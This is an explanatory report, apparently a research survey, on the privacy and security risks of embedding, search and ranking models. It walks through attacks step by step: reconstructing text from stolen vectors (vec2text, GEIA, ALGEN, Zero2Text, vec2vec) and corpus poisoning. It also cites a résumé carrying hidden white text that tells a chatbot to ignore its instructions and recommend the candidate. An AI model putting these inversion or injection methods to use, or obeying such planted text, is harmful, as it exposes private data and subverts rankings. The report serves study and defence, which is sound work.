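# Safety risks of language models used for embeddings, search and ranking

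## What do language models do when they write nothing, and where does harm enter?

Many language models turn texts into lists of numbers, find documents that resemble a question, put candidates in order, or sort items into classes, all without writing a sentence. Users see a ranking, a score or a label, often without knowing that a language model produced it. These systems can still do harm by leaking private text, letting strangers influence search results, ranking some people below others for bad reasons, or leading users to things that ought to stay hard to find. Many safety tools for language models inspect generated text, which these systems don't produce.

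These uses are very common. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on July 9, 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that only produces vectors, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since they count how often a model's files are fetched and not how much work the model then does.

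### From text to vector

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model called an encoder computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The vector has the same length whether the text is a four-word query or a full page. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists a default length of 1,536 numbers for the smaller of two current encoders and 3,072 for the larger.

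Baidya (2026) describes the steps in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. Each token gets a vector that depends on both the token and the tokens around it. Pooling then reduces these vectors to one, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a summary token.

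Many encoders are built from text generators. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google adapted its generative model, Gemini. Google let every token draw on the tokens after it as well as those before, averaged the token vectors, and scaled the result to 3,072 numbers. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba kept the generator's design, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. Alibaba's method adds an end marker to the input and keeps only the vector at that marker, because it is the only position that can draw on the whole text.

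To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

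Here is an example in two dimensions. Let the query be (1, 0), document A (0.8, 0.6) and document B (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and can be ignored. (OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 for the same convenience.) The sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for A and 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for B, so A ranks first.

Nothing guarantees in advance that a small angle will mean a good match. Encoders learn this through contrastive training. Each training example holds a query, a document that matches it, and some documents that don't, and training adjusts the encoder to pull the matching pair together and push the others away. Shanbhogue and colleagues use a loss which, in simplified form, is

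loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the query and its match, each s⁻ is the similarity to a wrong document, and τ (the temperature) is a small number that magnifies differences. Take the toy vectors again, with τ set at 0.1. If A is the right answer, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), about 0.88, and the loss is a modest 0.13. If B is the right answer, the fraction drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13, and training will swing B towards the query and A away from it. Most of the wrong documents cost nothing to collect, because the matches for other queries in the same batch can serve. Developers often add "hard negatives", which look right and aren't.

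The training pairs therefore determine what counts as "similar." Zhang and colleagues used another language model to write about 150 million pairs, then kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second stage of training. Baidya found that encoders trained to match paraphrases did much worse at finding answers to questions, even when they scored well on similarity tests. A question and its answer are seldom worded alike. Nobody writes down a rule for relevance that an auditor could read, which matters when the system ranks people.

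### What systems do with closeness

Dense retrieval finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's embedding. The retriever consists of the encoder and the index of stored vectors, which together choose the documents. The k highest-ranked results are called the top-k. Comparing a query with every stored vector is too slow for a collection of millions, so in practice indexes check only a promising subset. Baidya notes that the results are very likely, but not certain, to be the true nearest ones.

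Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reads the query with each retrieved document and reorders the list. An encoder can process every document before a query arrives, but a reranker has to process each document together with the query, so it only gets a short list. Zhang and colleagues' reranker is also a converted text generator. It receives an instruction, the query and a document, and computes the probabilities that its next word would be "yes" or "no". The relevance score is the probability of "yes" relative to that of "no".

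Clustering needs no query and groups texts whose vectors are close together. In the toy example, it would group A and B, because their similarity to each other is 0.96, higher than either's similarity to the query. To classify texts, a developer can embed the name of each class and give a new text the label with the closest vector, or train a small model on embeddings with known labels. In an OpenAI guide, a simple statistical model trained this way predicts the star ratings of food reviews from their vectors alone, with an average error of 0.39 stars. The guide also shows how to average the embeddings of all of a customer's reviews into one vector and use it to guess which products that customer will like.

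### One document's path

Suppose an applicant uploads a CV to a recruitment agency whose staff search by meaning. Encoders are used for this in practice. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, a 2026 paper, compares embedding models for the task.

The agency's software extracts the text and splits it into chunks, because an encoder can only process a limited amount of text at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 512 tokens as a typical limit. Chunks can be far smaller. In Baidya's tests, search quality levelled off at 32 tokens and fell sharply below about 16. The encoder turns each chunk into a vector, and the software stores the vectors in a vector database, which is built for fast similarity search. The database often also holds the original text and details such as its source and date. When a recruiter later types "nurse with intensive care experience", the same encoder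 embeds the query, the index returns the top-k chunks, and a reranker puts them in their final order.

| Step | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The applicant, partner sites, staff | Staff with access to the files |
| Splitting | The agency; outsiders only through what they upload | The agency |
| Encoding | Whoever controls the encoder | The agency, and the encoder's provider if it runs as a remote service |
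| Storage | Any account with insert rights | Any account with read rights, and anyone who steals a copy |
| Query | Anyone allowed to search | The agency, and again a remote provider |
| Top-k | Nobody directly; the stored vectors and the query settle it | The person searching |
| Reranking | Whoever controls the reranker | The person searching, and a remote provider |

Outsiders mostly add text at the first step, when documents enter the system. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw a trust boundary there because documents from strangers cross it and stay in storage. They treat splitting and indexing as internal stages that an attacker can reach only through documents that have already entered. The operator has less control over the collection than over the software. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists editors, indexers, third-party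 documents and internal contributors as sources that may add text to a system even when the retriever belongs entirely to the deployer. Vetting sources helps only partly, since *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) considers an approved source that turns malicious and submits documents with valid credentials.

The storage stage is internal only if outsiders can't insert vectors into the database. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) is about attackers who insert vectors directly, without a source document. A vector near the centre of the collection is closer to most of the others than any genuine entry is, so it can be returned for many unrelated queries.

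It is harder to pin down where someone could read a vector, because vectors move between systems. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, list databases, memory caches, traffic between services and stolen storage as places where an adversary might obtain one. An agency could restrict access to the folder of CVs and leave all of these open. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), access controls on the text "do nothing for the vector", which needs its own permissions.

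### Four kinds of harm

Embeddings can leak the text they were made from. Embedding inversion reconstructs all or much of the text, while attribute inference learns a single fact, such as a diagnosis, without rebuilding the rest. Attribute inference works like the star-rating exercise, but predicts a medical condition instead of a rating. Developers can easily miss the risk. OpenAI answers yes to the question "Can I share my embeddings online?" because customers own their input and output. That is a fair answer to the legal question, but it doesn't address what a stranger could learn from the embeddings.

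Outsiders can add documents to a searchable collection so that chosen queries return them, an attack called corpus poisoning. In the toy example, an attacker adds document C at (0.96, 0.28). C scores 0.96 against the query and takes first place from A, although the attacker has not changed A, B or the encoder. If the system shows only one result, the user no longer sees A.

Rankings can also disadvantage groups of people, or whole types of source, without an attacker. Two nurses with the same experience may describe it in different words, or one may write in a second language, so their CVs get different vectors. Even a tiny gap can exclude one of them, because a top-k list omits everyone ranked below place k. Whether real encoders disadvantage groups in this way, and by how much, has to be measured.

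In the fourth case, harm comes from a successful search. Someone looks for hazardous instructions in a large archive, or for the person behind an anonymous account, and similarity search finds the relevant passage even though it shares no keywords with the query. A milder version arises inside organisations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in these systems, warns that a query similar enough to confidential content may retrieve it.

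Security research has concentrated on the first two. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first acts. In 42, the attacker begins by planting material before any search takes place, and in 16 the attacker extracts protected knowledge. The security organisation OWASP's standard entry for the area, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, inversion and poisoning. Both schemes are organised around break-ins, so neither has a category for a ranking that is unfair with no attacker at work, or for an authorised user who searches ordinary documents with bad intent.

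### Where the subject stops

Almost all of this literature is about retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model writes an answer using retrieved documents. The recruitment agency uses the same technology as the retrieval half of such a system. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides RAG into the corpus, which determines what information is available; the retriever, which determines what the system selects; and the generator, which determines how the answer uses it. This report covers the corpus and the retriever, but not errors in the written answer.

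One of OWASP's scenarios involves both retrieval and generation. An applicant hides white text on the white background of a résumé, telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. Adding the résumé to the collection and returning it in a search are part of retrieval, but a chatbot that then obeys the hidden text has failed at generation. The same entry lists a loss of empathy in a chatbot's replies as a risk of RAG, but that is entirely a matter of generation.

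Researchers can measure retrieval on its own. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded which planted documents reached the top ten results, without generating any answers. The attacker in that study can publish a page that the system will index but cannot alter the query, the retriever or the clean documents. Retrieval also needs its own controls, such as checks on where a document came from and limits on who may retrieve it. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting malicious instructions, or training the generator to behave safely, can reduce harm once a document has reached the generator. Neither is enough by itself to prevent poisoning or the extraction of private material.

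An attacker can use a text generator against a system even if that system never generates text itself. In the attack that Elaasar and Lopes test, the adversary has a stolen vector and can send their own texts to the same encoder. A language model trained for the purpose guesses the original text, the encoder embeds the guess, and a second model revises the wording as long as each revision brings the new vector closer to the stolen one.

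## How much of a text can be rebuilt from its embedding?

An attacker can often rebuild a short sentence word for word from its embedding. Current attacks recover most of the words in a paragraph but seldom the exact text, and they recover mainly the gist of a full page. The results also depend on the encoder and on how ordinary the wording is. Attacks have improved quickly since 2020, when the best ones returned a set of words in no particular order.

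### From loose words to whole sentences

*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) tested an attacker who can send texts to an encoder but can't look inside it. The attacker embeds many public sentences, then trains a model to predict which words a sentence contained from its vector alone. On 100,000 sentences from books, embedded with the language model BERT, about 60% of the words the model predicted were in the sentence (precision), and it predicted about 60% of the words that were there (recall). Across four encoders, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ran from about 55% to 74%. The paper summarizes this as recovering 50 to 70% of the input words. Training the attack on Wikipedia instead of books lowered its scores by only two to five points, so the attacker doesn't need samples of the victim's kind of writing.

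Attacks that recover only an unordered set of words from an embedding can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) gives this example and then describes a worse problem. In its tests on chat messages and questions drawn from Wikipedia, such attacks recovered mostly stop words (common words such as "the" and "to") and fewer than 3% of named entities, such as people and places. An attack can therefore get a respectable F1 score while recovering almost no private content.

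Li and colleagues' own attack, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), generates text with GPT-2, a small language model. The attacker puts the vector where the first word would normally go and trains the model on pairs of vectors and sentences to output the sentence that produced each vector. GEIA recovered around 40% of named entities in the chat messages and 15% in the Wikipedia questions. For an input that mentioned environmental activism, hiking and a love of plants, one reconstruction included the words "I love plants and have a love for hiking".

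A fluent generator might produce a typical sentence without using the vector much. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) tests for this by comparing the probability that the attacker's model gives to hidden words with and without the vector. Li and colleagues made a simpler comparison. They tuned a GPT-2 model on the same chat data and gave it the first word of each message and the conversation so far, but no vector. It matched about 23% of the original words. With the vector, GEIA matched 60 to 72%, depending on the encoder, so most of its success came from the vector.

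### How vec2text works

GEIA makes one attempt at each text. Vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced, makes an attempt, checks it against the encoder and tries again. It treats inversion as a search for the text x̂ whose embedding lies closest to the stolen vector e:

x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the encoder, so φ(x) is the embedding of a candidate text x. Nobody could try every possible text, so the attacker trains two models to guide the search. The attack then runs as follows:

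1. The first model, the inverter, takes the stolen vector and writes a guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its vector back.
3. The second model, the corrector, takes the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It writes a revised text.
4. The attacker embeds the revision and returns to step 3, until the similarity stops rising or a set number of rounds has passed.

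To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues ran the inverter on texts they already had, including 5 million Wikipedia passages, and taught the corrector to turn each faulty guess into the right text. The corrector only learns to make a single correction, but the attacker can apply it repeatedly. Neither model needs access to the encoder's internal workings, so any customer of a commercial encoder could train them. At 2023 prices, embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35. (Later attacks manage with less, some without knowing the encoder or training a decoder for it.)

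Morris and colleagues show the process on a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist:

| Stage | Birth date | Birthplace | Description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| First correction | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
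| Second correction | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third correction | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first guess has the right name, country and month. Its similarity of 0.85 means its vector is about 32 degrees from the stolen one. The first correction gets the year and occupation right and narrows the angle to about 8 degrees, but the day and town are still wrong. The second correction fixes both, leaving only a missing comma, which the third correction restores.

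The attack relies on checking each guess against the encoder. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never received the guess's vector, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version. The starting point hardly matters, since the corrector reached 50.0% in 20 rounds from a string of random tokens, compared with 51.6% from a proper first guess.

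These percentages are exact-match rates, the share of reconstructions identical to the original. The best rate, 92%, came from Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) embedded with the open encoder GTR-base. The attack ran for 50 rounds and used beam search, which carries the several candidate texts closest to the target into the next round. Without beam search the rate was 40.6%, and the inverter alone reproduced no passages exactly. On text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder of the time, the best rate at the same length was 60.9%. A patient attacker can therefore reach 92% on short passages like those the models trained on, if the vectors have not been altered by noise or other defences.

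### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and used GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Three categories were instructions of the kind people give to chatbots: general instructions, paraphrases of those, and instructions about health. The other two were Wikipedia passages and short pieces of code. The attack made at most five corrections and did not use beam search.

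The table gives the exact-match rate in percent, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, with BERTScore (maximum 100) in brackets. BERTScore measures how well the tokens in the reconstruction match those in the original by comparing vectors that a language model assigns to each token based on its context. Changing a single word makes exact match fail, but BERTScore can stay high if the new word is a synonym.

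| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 (97.9) | 31.6 (96.2) | 14.8 (93.7) |
| General instructions | 24.5 (95.1) | 18.5 (93.7) | 11.1 (92.5) |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 (91.5) | 12.6 (88.7) | 8.1 (91.1) |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 (90.7) | 9.9 (89.0) | 9.0 (87.4) |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 (67.7) | 7.0 (47.1) | 6.0 (60.9) |

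OpenAI's encoder had the highest exact-match rate in every category. It also produces the longest vectors of the three, but the encoders differ in too many other ways for this test to show that length was the reason.

The health-related result may have little to do with medicine, though it looks alarming. Elaasar and Lopes used keywords such as "doctor" and "vaccine" to pick these texts, which are prompts rather than clinical notes. Many may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete easily. The paraphrases also suggest that wording matters. They reword general instructions while keeping the meaning, and exact matches fell for all three encoders. Elaasar and Lopes caution that the comparison can't isolate the cause, but a text in unusual words seems somewhat harder to rebuild than the same request in familiar ones.

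The high BERTScores are hard to interpret. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure what the attack would score with the wrong vector or with none, so it isn't clear how much of a score above 87 comes from writing plausible English on a common topic. They also didn't count how many names, numbers or sensitive facts the attack recovered.

All the exact-match rates are far below 92%, although these texts are shorter than 32 tokens. The attack was much weaker, with five rounds instead of 50 and only one candidate kept at each step, so Elaasar and Lopes don't treat their rates as an upper limit. They also trained the attack only once per encoder and report no confidence intervals. The gap between 9.9% and 9.0% on Wikipedia passages could easily reverse in another run. The gap between 47.4% and 14.8% on health-related instructions is much too large to come from the choice of 800 texts, though another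 training run might change its size.

Training the inverter on five high-end graphics cards took about 4 hours for GTR-base, 13 for OpenAI's encoder and 15 for Mistral's. Training each corrector took another 28 to 48 hours. But an attacker needs to train these two models only once per encoder, because they work on every vector that the encoder produces. Attacking 800 texts embedded with OpenAI's encoder then took about 55 minutes on a single card, or about four seconds per text. At that rate, a stolen database of a million short texts would take around seven weeks on one card and proportionally less on several.

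### Other lengths, other subjects and passwords

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the central findings of the original vec2text experiments using the models that Morris and colleagues had released. They got 94.0% exact matches in the best setting, compared with 92.0% in the original. On passages averaging 81 tokens, embedded with text-embedding-ada-002, they got 8.1%, compared with 8.0%.

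The attack is sensitive to length. Morris and colleagues trained one version on the OpenAI encoder for texts of up to 32 tokens and another for up to 128, but released only the second. When Seputis and colleagues used it on passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 4.8% exactly, compared with the 60.9% that Morris and colleagues reported for the 32-token version. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation. Shortness alone can't be the reason, because the same model did very well on questions from the website Quora, which average 16 tokens. It scored 95.1 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. One difference is that the Quora questions were complete, whereas the passages were cut off at the 32nd token. This sensitivity gives defenders little protection, since an attacker can train a separate version for each length.

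Results on unfamiliar subjects were less stable. On some collections, Seputis and colleagues roughly matched or exceeded the original study's scores. On others they scored much lower, with a BLEU score of 57.7 instead of 80.7 on Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, and 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical texts. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used versions of the model with more training, and they note that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts. The lower scores probably better reflect what someone can do with the published models today, though an attacker who trains on the right kind of text may do better.

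At least some encoders keep part of a string's spelling as well as its meaning. Passwords are a useful extreme case because most of them mean very little, so a vector that kept only meaning should be almost useless for recovering them. Seputis and colleagues took 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a 2015 leak and embedded them one at a time. The attack on text-embedding-ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones exactly (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, and the researchers don't know why. The experiment is weaker evidence about a password in a longer message, where the vector also has to represent the surrounding text.

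### Why longer texts are harder

An embedding has a fixed size, but its raw capacity is more than enough for texts of the lengths tested so far. With a vocabulary of around 30,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 15 bits of information, so 128 tokens carry at most about 1,900. A GTR-base vector has 768 numbers, usually stored in 32 bits each, for a total of 24,576 bits, more than ten times as much.

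But training rewards an encoder for getting similarity right and not for storing text, so details that rarely affect similarity have little influence on the vector. Pooling by averaging weakens those details further:

φ(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

where hᵢ is the vector for token i and n is the number of tokens. Changing one token in a text of 32 moves the average by about 1/32 of the change in that token's vector. In a text of 128, it moves the average by about 1/128. (The neighbouring tokens' vectors also shift a little, because each depends on its context.) The corrector works from the gap between two vectors, so the longer the text, the fainter the trace that each wrong word leaves.

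Morris and colleagues' results for OpenAI's older encoder fit this account. On passages of about 81 tokens, their best reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the target, but only 8% were exact, and a typical one had roughly a dozen wrong tokens. A text with a dozen mistakes therefore had nearly the same vector as the original.

Exact match is also harder to achieve for longer texts, because every token has to be right. If 60.9% of 32-token texts are rebuilt perfectly and mistakes fall on tokens independently, each token is right about 98.5% of the time. At that accuracy, an 81-token text would be rebuilt perfectly about 28% of the time. The measured rate was 8%, so the extra length explains much of the drop, but accuracy per token must also fall.

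Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that pooling can give two different texts the same vector, in which case no attacker could know which was the original. This is correct in principle, but such collisions haven't prevented reconstruction so far. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of them in their results and found none.

Morris and colleagues didn't test texts longer than 128 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed summaries of clinical trials that average 304 tokens. They embedded each reconstruction and measured its cosine similarity to the original embedding, which compares meaning rather than exact wording. The published vec2text model scored 0.70, and extra training on such summaries raised this to 0.77. Splitting each summary into sections and inverting them one by one gave 0.82. Their own decoder scored 0.87. It starts from a much larger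 language model (8 billion parameters) and takes the embedding as part of its prompt.

A reconstruction with a similarity of 0.87 can still contain many errors. The first guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.85 despite getting the birth date and town wrong, although scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable. A convincing text can also have the details wrong. Ondov and colleagues gave their decoder averages of two real embeddings, which corresponded to no actual trial, and showed each result to a medical expert beside a genuine summary. The experts mistook the invented summary for the real one in 44% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who inverts the embedding of a long document may therefore get believable medical details that are partly made up.

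Longer texts are harder to rebuild from an embedding, but splitting documents into chunks often removes this obstacle. The 32-token chunks that still worked well in Baidya's tests are as long as the texts on which vec2text has its best result. If a recruitment agency splits CVs into chunks this short, someone who steals all the vectors can invert them one at a time.

Representing a long text with a single vector helps protect it from being rebuilt, so systems that store many vectors per page give up most of that protection. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked a search model that treats each page as an image and stores about a thousand vectors for it, one for each small patch. From those vectors alone, they recovered 47% of the words on whole pages and 45% of the sensitive tokens, which they define as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms.

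### What a near miss can expose

The exact-match rate can understate the privacy risk. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on hospital notes in which invented names had already replaced the ones removed for confidentiality. They cut each note to 32 tokens and embedded it with GTR-base. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. In one of the failures, it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson" and changed the order of some words, but still recovered the fact that an infant remained intubated. Anyone with a list of the hospital's patients and staff could correct the surname.

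A diagnosis can be recovered in the same way. In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, the attack was given the OpenAI embedding of "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" and produced "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?" This counts as a failure under exact match, even though it names the right disease. The examples illustrate the kinds of error that occur, but they can't show how often a diagnosis is recovered, because some fall outside the length range of the main test.

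Near misses can also lose the detail that matters. GEIA failed to recover "Fresno" from a question about that city's population in 7 out of 10 attempts, and mostly produced a similar question about an unnamed city. In the hospital notes, vec2text did best on general words like "arrived" and worst on more specific descriptions containing terms such as "hypoxic". BERTScore would rate many of these reconstructions highly because most of the sentence is right. Neither measure counts how many secrets were recovered. That requires counting names or diagnoses directly, as Morris and colleagues did for names. Elaasar and Lopes made no such count, so we can't tell from their study how often names can be recovered from the newer commercial encoders.

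An attacker who can query the encoder can confirm some reconstructions without the original text, by embedding them and comparing the results with the stolen vectors. If the similarity is exactly 1, the text is almost certainly right, since two different texts rarely share a vector. The attacker can therefore pick out the perfect reconstructions from a large stolen collection and treat the rest as leads. But if a long text has a similarity of 0.99, the attacker can't tell from this check whether a name or diagnosis is wrong.

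## What do vectors reveal to an attacker who knows little about the system?

An attacker with few resources can often learn what a stolen vector's text is about, and sometimes a name or a diagnosis, but rarely its wording. Vec2text needs unrestricted access to the encoder, both to train and to run. Newer attacks need less. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) works from a small leak of texts paired with their vectors, far fewer than the roughly 8,000 pairs used in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024). *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked texts, only the ability to query the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the least demanding attack, vec2vec, which needs only a large set of vectors. The attacker doesn't have to know which encoder made them.

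*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares attacks by what the attacker must have. The table below adapts that comparison and adds vec2vec, which the paper omits. The amounts come from the papers on the attacks.

| Attack | Queries to the victim's encoder | Texts paired with their vectors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | In training and in use | Millions | Two models per encoder |
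| GEIA | Only to make pairs | About 100,000 | One model per encoder |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | None | About 8,000, leaked | A stand-in encoder and a decoder |
| ALGEN | None | 1 to 1,000, leaked | One decoder, reusable for any encoder |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 per text | None | None |
| vec2vec | None | None, but tens of thousands of vectors | One translator per pair of encoders |

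vec2vec requires neither access to the encoder nor leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues write that every attack requires one or the other, which is true only of the attacks they list. ALGEN uses the text behind each leaked vector, although they describe it as needing only the vectors.

### A few leaked pairs

ALGEN separates decoding from conversion. The attacker first trains a decoder that turns vectors from an encoder of their own into text. Chen and colleagues did this with 150,000 public sentences, in three hours on one graphics card. The victim's encoder uses different coordinates, so the attacker must also convert its vectors, and the leaked pairs show how. If vᵢ is the victim's vector for leaked text i, and aᵢ is the attacker's own vector for the same text, the attacker looks for the matrix W that minimises

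Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

This is ordinary least squares. It has an exact solution, so the conversion takes one step and no training.

Chen and colleagues measure success with Rouge-L, a score of up to 100 that rises as more words appear in the same order in both texts. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 depending on the encoder, and about 41 on two of OpenAI's encoders. The decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, which need no conversion, so most of the shortfall from 100 comes from decoding.

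The paper also overstates the attack's performance with a single leaked pair by calling it partially successful. ALGEN scored 10 in that case, compared with 7 for random vectors. With one pair, the standard least-squares solution turns every stolen vector into a scaled copy of the same vector, a₁, so the decoder gets almost no information about the individual text. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

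ALGEN did worse on unfamiliar material. When Chen and colleagues trained the decoder on general web text and attacked passages from a search collection, scores fell to between 15 and 22. Even on familiar text, the F1 score for named entities was only 20 to 24%. It was about 30% for organisations and below 16% for dates. But the attack can work across languages. An English decoder produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the vector of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon.

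### Only queries to the encoder

Zero2Text builds its guess one token at a time and uses the victim's encoder to steer. Each round works as follows:

1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds the resulting phrases with their own encoder and converts the vectors into the victim's coordinates, using a matrix like ALGEN's.
3. The attacker sends the most promising phrases to the victim's encoder and gets their true vectors back. Each phrase and its vector make a new pair, so the attacker fits the matrix again.
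4. The attacker scores every phrase on how natural it is and how close its vector lies to the stolen one, then keeps the ten best.

The attacker needs no sample of the victim's texts because the matrix only has to work near one stolen vector. On OpenAI's two text-embedding-3 encoders, Zero2Text had Rouge-L scores of about 25 or 26 on both general search passages and medical abstracts. In one example, on a different encoder, the original text described BACnet, a protocol for building automation. The reconstruction had the right name and purpose but added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry, which the original didn't say.

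In the same tests, ALGEN scored about 14 and vec2text 8 or 9. But Kim and colleagues gave these two methods only 1,000 training pairs, from a different kind of text, whereas vec2text normally trains on millions. Zero2Text also sent an average of 2,180 queries per text, or more than 400,000 for the 200 texts in each test. An attacker would need only 100,000 queries to make as many training pairs as GEIA used. Zero2Text therefore suits an attacker with a few valuable vectors better than one with a whole database.

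### How vec2vec translates without any pairs

An attacker may have a stolen database of vectors but no access to the encoder that produced them. Jha and colleagues assume that this attacker knows only that the vectors came from text and what language the text was in. The attacker can freely use another encoder and tries to translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's vector space, where inversion tools already work.

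This is possible because different encoders tend to place the same texts close together. In the earlier example, documents A (0.8, 0.6) and B (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96. A second encoder might rotate both vectors by a quarter turn, putting A at (−0.6, 0.8) and B at (−0.8, 0.6). The two vectors for A then have a similarity of 0, so comparing them directly doesn't reveal that they represent the same document. But the similarity between A and B is still 0.96. With enough documents, an attacker can use the pattern of similarities to work out how to rotate one set of vectors onto the other. Jha and colleagues conjecture that encoders with the same training objective converge on a shared structure, which a translator can learn.

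Vec2vec uses small neural networks. An input adapter for each encoder (A₁ and A₂) carries its vectors into a shared space. A common network, T, processes them there, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) carries them out again. Translating from the unknown encoder to the known one, and back, is then

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))  and  F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))

where x is a vector from the unknown encoder and y a vector from the known one. The x's and y's come from different texts, so nothing tells the translator what the right answer for any single vector is. Four losses take the place of right answers.

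The **adversarial loss** makes translated vectors look genuine. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a vector really came from the target encoder. In the standard form, for translations out of the unknown encoder, the loss is

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(F₁(x)))]

where E is the average over a set of vectors. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the translator to lower it. Vec2vec has four such terms, two for finished translations and two for vectors in the shared space. Looking genuine isn't enough, however. A translator could turn every nurse's CV into a convincing vector for an accountant's.

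The **reconstruction loss** stops the adapters from discarding information. It takes a vector into the shared space and back out to its own encoder's coordinates, and penalises any change:

E‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖² + E‖B₂(T(A₂(y))) − y‖²

The **cycle-consistency loss** does the same for a round trip through the other encoder's coordinates. It stands in for the missing pairs, since a translation that loses track of the original can't return to it:

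E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

The **distance-preserving loss** keeps similar texts similar. If A and B score 0.96 before translation, they should score 0.96 afterwards. For a batch of n vectors from each encoder, this gives

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))² ]

(The paper prints the formula with the x's set against translated y's. Those come from unrelated texts, so the version here compares each pair with its own translation, which fits the purpose of the loss.)

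For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method had a top-1 accuracy of 91%, meaning that for 91% of translated vectors, the nearest neighbour was the true vector of the same text. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed any one of the cycle loss, the distance loss or the discriminators in the shared space, and also when they skipped tuning the training settings.

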